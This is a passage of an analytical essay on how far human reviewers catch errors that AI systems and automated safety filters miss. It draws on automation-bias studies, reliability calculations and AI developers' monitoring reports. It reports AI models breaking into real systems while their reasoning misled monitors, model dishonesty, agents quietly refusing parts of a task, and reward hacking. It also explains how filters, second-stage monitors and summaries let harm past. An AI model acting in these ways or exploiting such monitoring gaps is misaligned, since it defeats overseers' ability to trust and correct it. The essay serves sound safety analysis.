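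Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would help. They compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals, all of whom had the aid. On average, participants missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events and followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure. If two people had each missed 31 per cent independently, a pair would have missed about 10 per cent. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which must have limited how closely they watched. Still, real co-pilots have other work too, and both members of each pair had instructions to monitor the events.

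Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Explaining automation bias to them reduced only commission errors. Participants with this training followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 per cent after the normal training, but they missed as many unannounced events as the other participants. A wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, but they have no cue to look for an event that the aid doesn't announce.

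In a separate exercise, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that an aircraft's computer and its engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. When she told them how reliable each source was, most chose the more reliable one, and they showed no general preference for the computer. She concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and believed the computer over them.

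### Cancers that the software missed

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) treated a person and a computer as two components of one system, as a reliability engineer would. The software marked suspicious areas on breast X-rays, and a trained reader decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. An earlier British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases had found no significant difference in the readers' average accuracy when they used the software. But the software missed only about 16 of the cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

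Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases that included 20 cancers the software had missed. It had put no marks on nine of them and marked only the wrong areas on the other 11. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and 19 others saw them without.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
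| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the group with the software recalled fewer women in every category, so those readers may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Reluctance probably does not explain the whole difference between the groups, which was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers but only 9 for correctly marked ones. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, readers with the software still found only 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54 per cent for readers without it.

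The readers had some reason to be reassured when the software marked nothing. All 20 who used it had taken part in the earlier trial, where each set of 60 cases contained 6 to 11 healthy women without marks and only one or two unmarked cancers. Few seem to have noticed that the software was now missing two-thirds of the cancers instead of under a third. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it was missing the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than before.

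The earlier trial's average result had concealed this weakness. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) later reanalysed the trial's data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* because common assessment methods can miss the harm a computer aid does to some decisions.

The figures in the table can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the dependence came from the software's influence and how much from shared difficulty. Readers without the software missed 43 per cent of the cancers that the software had missed, but only 10 per cent of the others. In the earlier trial, the software missed about 27 per cent of cancers. At that proportion, readers on their own would miss about 19 per cent of all cancers, which is close to the usual miss rate of around 20 per cent.

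Shared difficulty therefore raises the miss rate from 19 to 43 per cent, which corresponds to a degree of dependence of 30 per cent. Readers who saw the software's output missed 61 per cent of the same cancers, which raises the degree of dependence to 52 per cent, almost exactly THERP's high level. On these figures, hiding the output from the reader would remove less than half of the dependence.

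### Doctors and language models

A language model offers a doctor a complete diagnosis instead of marks on a film. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and judging its output, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

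Doctors given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for those given flawed advice. The second figure includes three cases where the advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice got the other three wrong about 38 per cent of the time. Some of them never read the advice, so the error rate was probably higher among those who did.

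The degree of dependence is hard to estimate because no group in this trial worked without AI. The estimate is 32 per cent if unaided doctors would have been wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases, as doctors given sound advice were, and 18 per cent if unaided doctors would have been wrong in 25 per cent. Twenty hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it cannot show whether training reduced the bias.

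Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' own answers before showing them any advice. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw the answer of an AI system called CORA, with citations to medical literature, and could change their own. CORA ran on the language model Llama-4 Scout, and its errors arose naturally rather than being planted by the researchers.

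The counts that Chanda and colleagues report are enough to reconstruct how the doctors did when CORA was right and when it was wrong.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctors right before seeing it | Doctors right after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |
| All | 736 | 71% | 83% |

Doctors on their own got 29 per cent of all questions wrong, but 48 per cent of those that CORA got wrong. After seeing CORA's answers, they got 66 per cent of those same questions wrong. The degree of dependence is 26 per cent from shared difficulty alone and 52 per cent with CORA's influence included. Both figures are very close to those for the mammography software, though this must be partly luck because both studies were small.

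Each doctor committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, so the first judgement was blind, but CORA's answer could still sway the final one. CORA was wrong in 92 cases. In 48 of these the doctor had started with the right answer, and in 17 of those 48 the doctor gave it up. In the other 44 the doctor was also wrong at first, and none went on to find the right answer. A hospital that compared the doctors' first answers with CORA's would have seen a disagreement in all 48 cases where only the doctor was right, but also in 171 where only CORA was right, and someone would have had to settle them all.

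The doctors' review of CORA's answers added more errors than it removed. They ended with the right answer in 31 of the cases that CORA got wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of those it got right. CORA alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time, and doctors who had seen its answer were right 82.6 per cent of the time. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two randomised trials that point in a similar direction, in which doctors with an AI model did better than doctors with conventional resources but not clearly better than the model alone.

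*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's preparatory assessment. They could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But nobody planted errors in the chatbot's assessments, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the doctors would have caught one.

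### Experience and explanations

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw the researchers' own ratings, presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

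| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 75% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 69% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 45% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The calculation assumes that radiologists would be as accurate without suggestions as they were with correct ones, so it probably overstates dependence. For example, if inexperienced radiologists working alone would have been wrong 40 per cent of the time, their figure would be 67 per cent, which is still above THERP's high level. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so they differed mostly in how they handled wrong ones. However, a wrong rating on this scale does not always mean a missed cancer.

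Experience seems to help in other studies too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong AI output more often than their colleagues did. It also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, who were much less accurate when given wrong advice than when working unaided.

There is poor evidence for designers' hope that people would catch more errors if the machine's output came with an explanation. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists saw heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI model. They still made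 a biased decision in about one in five of the cases the researchers had manipulated.

### Code and computer tasks

Programmers now often give a whole task to an AI agent, a system that plans the work, edits files and runs tests on its own. They then review work they may not have watched the agent do. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research finding that developers skip critical review of AI-written code and rate it as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

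Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the condition, the agent's code was correct, contained a defect that made the checks fail, or contained a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily found the defects that made the checks fail but often missed the silent ones, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Many did some checking but ran nothing that could have exposed the defect. Some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

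In interviews before the experiment, regular users of AI described how their attention had lapsed. One examined the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another began checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Several recognised their lapses only in retrospect, so a reviewer's report that he checks carefully is weak evidence that he does.

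A clearer record of what the agent did may not help people catch its errors much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants could watch the browser, read a log of every action and correct the agent, but ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium's annual passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the log listed three items as added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained only two.

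The researchers then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. These results are imprecise because each study had 12 people, but they agree with the medical evidence that explaining a machine's reasoning can persuade reviewers without helping them test the result.

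### Approving an agent's commands

Many coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of how well users check, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, but they also reject plans for reasons other than errors, such as a change of mind.

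Anthropic ran a more informative experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 refused the command, and the other 86.4 per cent approved it. Testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95 per cent after 50 or more requests.

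The testers' overall result is near the top of the handbook's range for a routine check without written materials, which ends at 90 per cent, and their result late in a session is above that range. The experiment had no group that judged the same commands outside a session, so the basic failure probability is unknown. If testers would have missed 10 per cent of the dangerous commands when asked about them directly, the degree of dependence was 85 per cent, well above THERP's high level.

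The experiment may have made the testers look worse than ordinary users for two reasons. They worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command could not harm anything of their own. And those who clicked through requests fastest may have been overrepresented among those who reached 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the figures to justify replacing permission requests with an automated check. But the miss rate is so high that the testers' review would still be a poor check after a large correction.

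Real users also start a quarter of interactive sessions with the agent in a mode that skips permission requests. If users in the other sessions did as well as the testers, people would stop only about 10 per cent of dangerous commands overall. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

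### Where reviewers resist

People sometimes keep a correct answer when an AI system gives them a wrong one. In the dermatology study, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

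Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. The doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those it had persuaded may have rated them more generously. Even so, the gap is very large, and the doctors' behaviour was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93 per cent of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 66 per cent of the others. But CORA chose its own citations, so a doctor who counts them as a second opinion makes the same mistake as the man at Minot who confirmed a schedule against a whiteboard copied from the same meetings.

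Two studies of clinicians reviewing machine-written text found very different rates of missed errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which doctors reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. The review *For the record* cites a study of notes produced by speech recognition, in which clinicians' corrections reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. About 12 per cent of the errors therefore remained, close to the handbook's 10 per cent for a routine check with written materials.

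The most likely reason is that clinicians correcting notes on their own consultations already know what the notes should say, and can compare the draft with a memory that does not come from the machine. Speech recognition also tends to produce wrong words that look odd on the page, unlike a language model's errors, which usually read smoothly. Errors were common in these notes too, so the clinicians had good reason to look for them.

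A failed test helps a programmer in the same way that memory helps a clinician, by contradicting the agent's work even when the programmer suspects nothing. Experienced radiologists may resist wrong suggestions better because they form a firmer opinion of their own from the film. None of this helps much when the machine leaves something out. *For the record* notes that clinicians may find omissions in a draft particularly hard to spot, because they have to notice what is missing rather than correct what is there.

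## How much credit can human review get beside automated AI safeguards?

Companies that run AI systems usually combine automated safeguards, which block or flag harmful behaviour, with some human review. In the simplest arrangement, a filter and a person both check conversations or actions for harm. To work out how much harm gets past both, an analyst needs to know how often the person misses the cases that the filter missed.

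### A filter and a reviewer

Suppose a filter misses 1 harmful case in 100 and a reviewer misses 1 in 10. The reviewer's figure is a basic failure probability, measured on a mixture of harmful cases without showing him the filter's verdicts. These are the same probabilities as those for the technician and the checker in the valve example, so the THERP equations give the same results.

| Level of dependence | Share of the filter's misses that the reviewer also misses | Harmful cases that both miss | Credit for the reviewer |
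|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.10% | 10-fold |
| Low | 14.5% | 0.145% | 6.9-fold |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 0.23% | 4.4-fold |
| High | 55% | 0.55% | 1.8-fold |
| Complete | 100% | 1% | None |

The first and last rows follow from the definitions of zero and complete dependence, so they bound the combined miss rate for any filter and reviewer with these individual miss rates, as long as dependence isn't negative. These bounds can be enough for a decision. If a company can tolerate 1 miss in 100, it doesn't need to assume anything about the reviewer. One that can tolerate only 1 in 10,000 needs a better filter or reviewer, because even full independence gives 1 in 1,000.

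The three rows in between have no such basis. Swain and Guttmann chose those fractions because the results seemed believable for reactor crews. Under their guidelines, the level depends on how close two tasks are in time and space and how similar two people are in status and training. These criteria make little sense for software. It matters more whether the filter and the reviewer use the same evidence, whether the reviewer knows the filter's result, and whether the cases that are hard for the filter are also hard for people.

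In experiments, mammography readers and dermatologists who saw a machine's wrong output had a degree of dependence of about 52 per cent, which would put the joint miss rate in the example at 0.57 per cent. High dependence is therefore a sensible first guess for a filter and a reviewer, but the experiments can't confirm it for any particular pair because they involved different tasks and machines.

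The THERP handbook also leaves out sabotage, but an AI filter faces deliberate attacks every day. Someone who wants dangerous information can reword a request until it gets past the filter, then keep using that wording. The filter's miss rate on those later requests is close to 1, whatever its average, so the reviewer is the only safeguard left.

### What the reviewer gets to see

All of these levels assume that the reviewer looks at every case. Large services have too many cases for that, so people often review only the ones the filter flags and never see the ones it misses. Dependence is then complete, however skilled the reviewers are and however little they trust the filter.

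A common precaution is to show reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases as well. If they see 2 per cent of these, 98 per cent of the filter's misses still reach nobody, and the reviewer misses a tenth of the rest. The joint miss rate is

0.01 × (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 0.00982,

or 0.982 per cent.

| What the reviewer sees | Both miss, with zero dependence on the cases he sees | Both miss, with high dependence on the cases he sees |
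|---|---|---|
| Every case | 0.10% | 0.55% |
| Flagged cases and a 2% sample that contains half of the filter's misses | 0.55% | 0.775% |
| Flagged cases and a random 2% of the others | 0.982% | 0.991% |
| Flagged cases only | 1% | 1% |

When reviewers see a random 2 per cent of unflagged cases, the combined miss rate differs by less than a hundredth of a percentage point between zero and high dependence. The small share of cases reviewed limits the benefit of review more than the dependence level does. To halve the filter's miss rate with random samples, even independent reviewers would have to read 56 per cent of the unflagged cases.

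A sample chosen by a different method can do much better. User complaints, unusual spending or a second detector with a different design might point to the cases worth reading. If such a sample is no larger but contains half of the filter's misses, the joint rate falls to 0.55 per cent, the same as if a highly dependent reviewer read everything.

Human review of flagged cases can also let through more harm than the filter alone. The table assumes that reviewers can't release anything the filter has flagged. If they can, and they wrongly clear 1 in 10 of the harmful cases it flags, another 9.9 per cent of all harmful cases get through, raising the total from 1 to 10.9 per cent. A company may accept this because its reviewers also release many harmless cases, but the review then reduces false alarms and adds nothing to safety.

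A shared fault can disable the filter and the review at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's biological-weapons filter from blocking conversations. It also switched off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. Anthropic later ran one of its models over everything people had typed in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. An analyst who had multiplied the filter's miss rate by the reviewers' miss rate would have been wrong about all of these conversations, even if both rates were accurate.

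### False alarms and summaries

Reviewers of flagged cases may spend most of their time on harmless ones. If the service in the example handles a million cases, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the reviewers' queue will contain 990 harmful cases and 9,990 harmless ones. A reviewer who dismissed every case would be right 91 per cent of the time.

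OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study of AI models that searched the logs of AI agents for misbehaviour. The best detection rate was about 98 per cent, for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. But there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If real cases were ten times rarer and the model flagged harmless logs at the same rate, there would be about 15 false alarms for each catch. People who dismiss many false alarms in a row probably become more likely to dismiss a true one, just as people who approve many safe commands in a row become more likely to approve a dangerous one.

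A developer can shorten the review queue by adding a second automated stage, but that stage will also miss some cases. In an April 2026 risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic describes monitors that read much of the company's internal use of AI agents. One monitor has a second stage that discards 95 per cent of the flags and summarises the rest, so about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. When staff tested this stage by planting five transcripts from an exercise in which people had acted out misbehaviour, it forwarded four. The first stage also flagged two real incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a person through the second stage, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour.

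If the second stage passes on 80 per cent of the harmful cases the monitor catches, the researchers never see the other 20 per cent and can't catch them, however careful they are. But five transcripts are far too few to establish that rate.

The summaries create a subtler problem, because a researcher who reads a model's account of a transcript can find only what that account contains. Suppose the reviewer in the example sees only a summary of each case, and the summary leaves out the harmful part in half of the cases that the filter missed. He misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 55 per cent altogether, which is high dependence. The share of omissions corresponds to *a* in THERP's general equation. It is likely to be large when the same model writes the summaries and runs the filter, because the summaries will tend to omit whatever the model failed to recognise as harmful. Developers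 often build their monitors from their own internal models, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026).

An AI agent's explanations of its own actions can mislead both software and people. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises, after a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, while its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read such reasoning and found they would have missed this incident because they treated that description as accurate. The company's investigators had made a similar mistake. In July they first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated, and Anthropic has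 since said it relied too heavily on what the model wrote.

The investigators also gave the results of the model's commands, one at a time and without the earlier reasoning, to separate copies of the same model. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. This was in effect a blind check, and it improved the answer even though the same model did the checking. A human reviewer could likewise read an agent's commands and their results before reading its explanation.

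Reviewers can't always read the original records. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million pieces of files. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the investigators spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to read this material and were still unsure whether the models' accounts were true. The investigators could at least go back to the records with new questions, which a reviewer who has only a finished summary can't do.

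### What AI developers claim for human review

Anthropic has included people in its published safety arguments since its first risk report. Anthropic (2025) lists informal monitoring by employees during ordinary work alongside automated monitoring of its coding agent and of proposed code changes. The company's February 2026 report again has sections on informal monitoring, automated monitoring and incident response.

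In the April 2026 report, Anthropic calls employees' ordinary review of the model's work an important form of monitoring, because employees know its common mistakes and don't take its claims at face value. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and testing. They picked a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores, and found few important cases that the automated scorers had missed. This is the right kind of sample, since it includes cases that nothing had flagged, but tens of hours can cover only a tiny part of the traffic. In the illustrative service, reading 2 per cent of the unflagged cases would mean reading about 20,000 of them, with only about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of the filter's ten misses in the sample.

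Anthropic did not evaluate how well its staff's follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer would reject), so nobody has measured the conditional failure probability of the human part of the system. Anthropic expects these investigations to catch blatant cases but perhaps not subtle ones.

The report's argument also depends, less obviously, on a monitor's misses being independent from one act to the next. Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably act more than once, which gives the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful acts. If its misses are independent, two acts both escape 1 time in 100. But if the monitor misses every act of one kind and catches all others, a model that repeats the missed kind is never caught. Averaged across models that each repeat one kind of act, two acts then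 both escape 10 per cent of the time, the same as one.

By August 2026 Anthropic had a more formal argument, described in Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The argument breaks each risk down into the chance that a form of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if one were false, namely that current models have little ability to misbehave covertly. In HRA terms, that is a common cause, and an analyst who multiplied the separate estimates as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the risk. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice serious misbehaviour, citing the break-ins from its security exercises, which it found only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs.

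Outside review of such a document can be highly dependent too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August report for METR using only its internal version. They could find faults in its reasoning but had little chance of finding facts that its writers had missed. METR's later investigation of the break-ins should be a much more independent check, because an agreement gives METR access to transcripts and employees.

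OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI also audits current traffic and tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. The audits are the most relevant to dependence because they can find cases that no layer flagged.

AINews gives figures for an earlier version of this system, which processed tens of millions of records of coding agents at work and sent about 1,000 to people, or fewer than 1 in 10,000. It flagged every incident that employees had reported on their own. That counts in the monitor's favour, but it also means the employees reported nothing the monitor missed, so on this evidence their reports should get no credit as a second check. The number of incidents that both missed is unknown.

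None of these figures would satisfy a nuclear regulator, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that they would. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes structured safety arguments like those of other industries as a goal, and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, favours several layers of safeguards because each has weaknesses. It also warns that using AI can encourage automation bias. Such bias in the human layer is one way that layers fail at the same time.

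### Rules that require a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest protection, since explaining automation bias to the students in Skitka's flight simulator did not help them notice events the computer had failed to announce.

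The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when software matches a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each of them wrongly confirms 1 false match in 10, two independent people would both confirm 1 false match in 100, while two highly dependent people would both confirm 5.5 in 100.

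The word "separately" suggests that the legislators wanted something closer to the first figure. But both people normally look at the same pair of images, which the software chose because they resemble each other. Mayfield's fingerprint posed the same problem, and having the two people work separately doesn't remove it. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such software.

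Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, so companies still have a year to decide what "separately" means in practice.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). A month earlier, a Biden administration memorandum had prohibited using AI to bypass existing launch procedures, GZERO Media reports. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither country had been about to hand control to AI and called human control a good place to start.

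The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 covered more kinds of decision but produced a vaguer commitment. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

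These commitments require a person to be present, and the nuclear one requires that person to make the decision, but neither requires that he have any source of information other than the machine. An officer who sees only an AI system's conclusion that missiles are on their way is like a reviewer who reads only summaries. He may have full authority to refuse but no grounds to do so. A requirement for independence would have to specify what he sees. For instance, it might require that he see readings from a second kind of sensor before he learns the system's conclusion.

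Having a person present still has some value, because he can refuse an order that seems senseless and can be held responsible for the decision. But an analyst couldn't give him credit for catching the machine's errors without knowing what information he had besides the machine's output.

### Why human review can be worth having anyway

Even highly dependent reviewers can be useful, because they sometimes notice kinds of failure the filter wasn't built to find. A Benzinga story carried by Webull reports that AI agents at Anthropic refused to do parts of a task, and that nobody noticed until someone reviewed the work by hand three days later. A filter that looks for dangerous actions would be unlikely to flag skipped work.

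People also find problems by chance while doing other work. Anthropic's first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and overlooked a group of test runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found that they contained a fourth incident. Conversely, the company's automated monitors had earlier detected several instances of a model being dishonest that employees had missed.

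The first table gives such discoveries too little credit because it counts each case separately. When a reviewer finds a new kind of failure, the developer can change the filter and prevent every later case of that kind. Suppose the filter always misses a recurring kind of failure, and reviewers see a random 2 per cent of unflagged cases and recognise 90 per cent of the failures of this kind that they see. After 200 occurrences, there is a 97 per cent chance that a reviewer has caught at least one. If dependence is high and reviewers recognise only 45 per cent, the chance is still 84 per cent, even though the same sample hardly changed the joint miss rate.

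This argument works only if the harm from the first 200 cases is bearable and people recognise the failure more easily than the filter does. It does not apply to a failure that is catastrophic the first time. For irreversible harm, review has to come earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one way to do this. After the break-ins, the company paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and it is keeping some of them closed until people have reviewed them. There are far fewer environments than training runs, so reviewers have a chance of examining every one.

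### Planting the filter's own misses

A developer can measure the conditional failure probability directly by giving reviewers harmful cases that the filter is known to miss. These cases can come from past incidents, user reports and exercises in which people try to get past the filter. Staff mix these cases into ordinary work without telling the reviewers, then count how many the reviewers miss. The developer doesn't have to assume a level of dependence, because the measured rate already includes the effects of shared difficulty, trust in the filter and inattention.

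Staff can't measure how often the reviewer misses cases that the filter also misses by planting a random mixture of harmful cases, because the filter would have caught 99 per cent of them. His miss rate on the whole mixture would be close to his basic failure probability. In the example, it would be about 10 per cent even if he missed every case that the filter missed.

The number of planted cases limits how much credit the developer can claim. The table gives the highest miss rate compatible with each result at 95 per cent confidence, and the resulting joint miss rate if the filter misses 1 case in 100.

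| Cases planted | Cases the reviewers missed | Highest compatible miss rate | Joint miss rate the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 39% | 0.39% |
| 40 | 4 | 21% | 0.21% |
| 140 | 14 | 15% | 0.15% |
| 29 | 0 | 10% | 0.10% |

Almost any developer could collect ten cases. If reviewers catch nine of them, the result supports two-and-a-half-fold credit, which is more than an assumption of high dependence would allow.

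The planted cases have to enter where real ones do, before any sampling, second stage or summary, and a case that never reaches a person has to count as a miss. Otherwise the test measures how well reviewers do on a selection of cases they would not normally see. Anthropic's five transcripts went in before the second stage, but the test ended when four of them reached the queue. Recording what the researchers did with those four would have been enough to test the people as well.

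Staff should also plant harmful cases sparingly, because reviewers who see one every hour will probably do better than they would in normal work, where such cases are rare. If staff show the filter's verdict on these cases to only half of the reviewers, they can compare the two groups to measure how much of the dependence comes from trust in the filter, which is the only part that hiding the verdict would remove.

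Planted cases also go out of date. A developer who learns of a miss will normally retrain the filter to catch that kind of case, and reviewers' results on the old cases are then little evidence of how well they catch what the new filter misses. The test therefore needs a steady supply of new misses, and people who didn't build the filter should look for them, since its builders are likely to overlook the same cases again.
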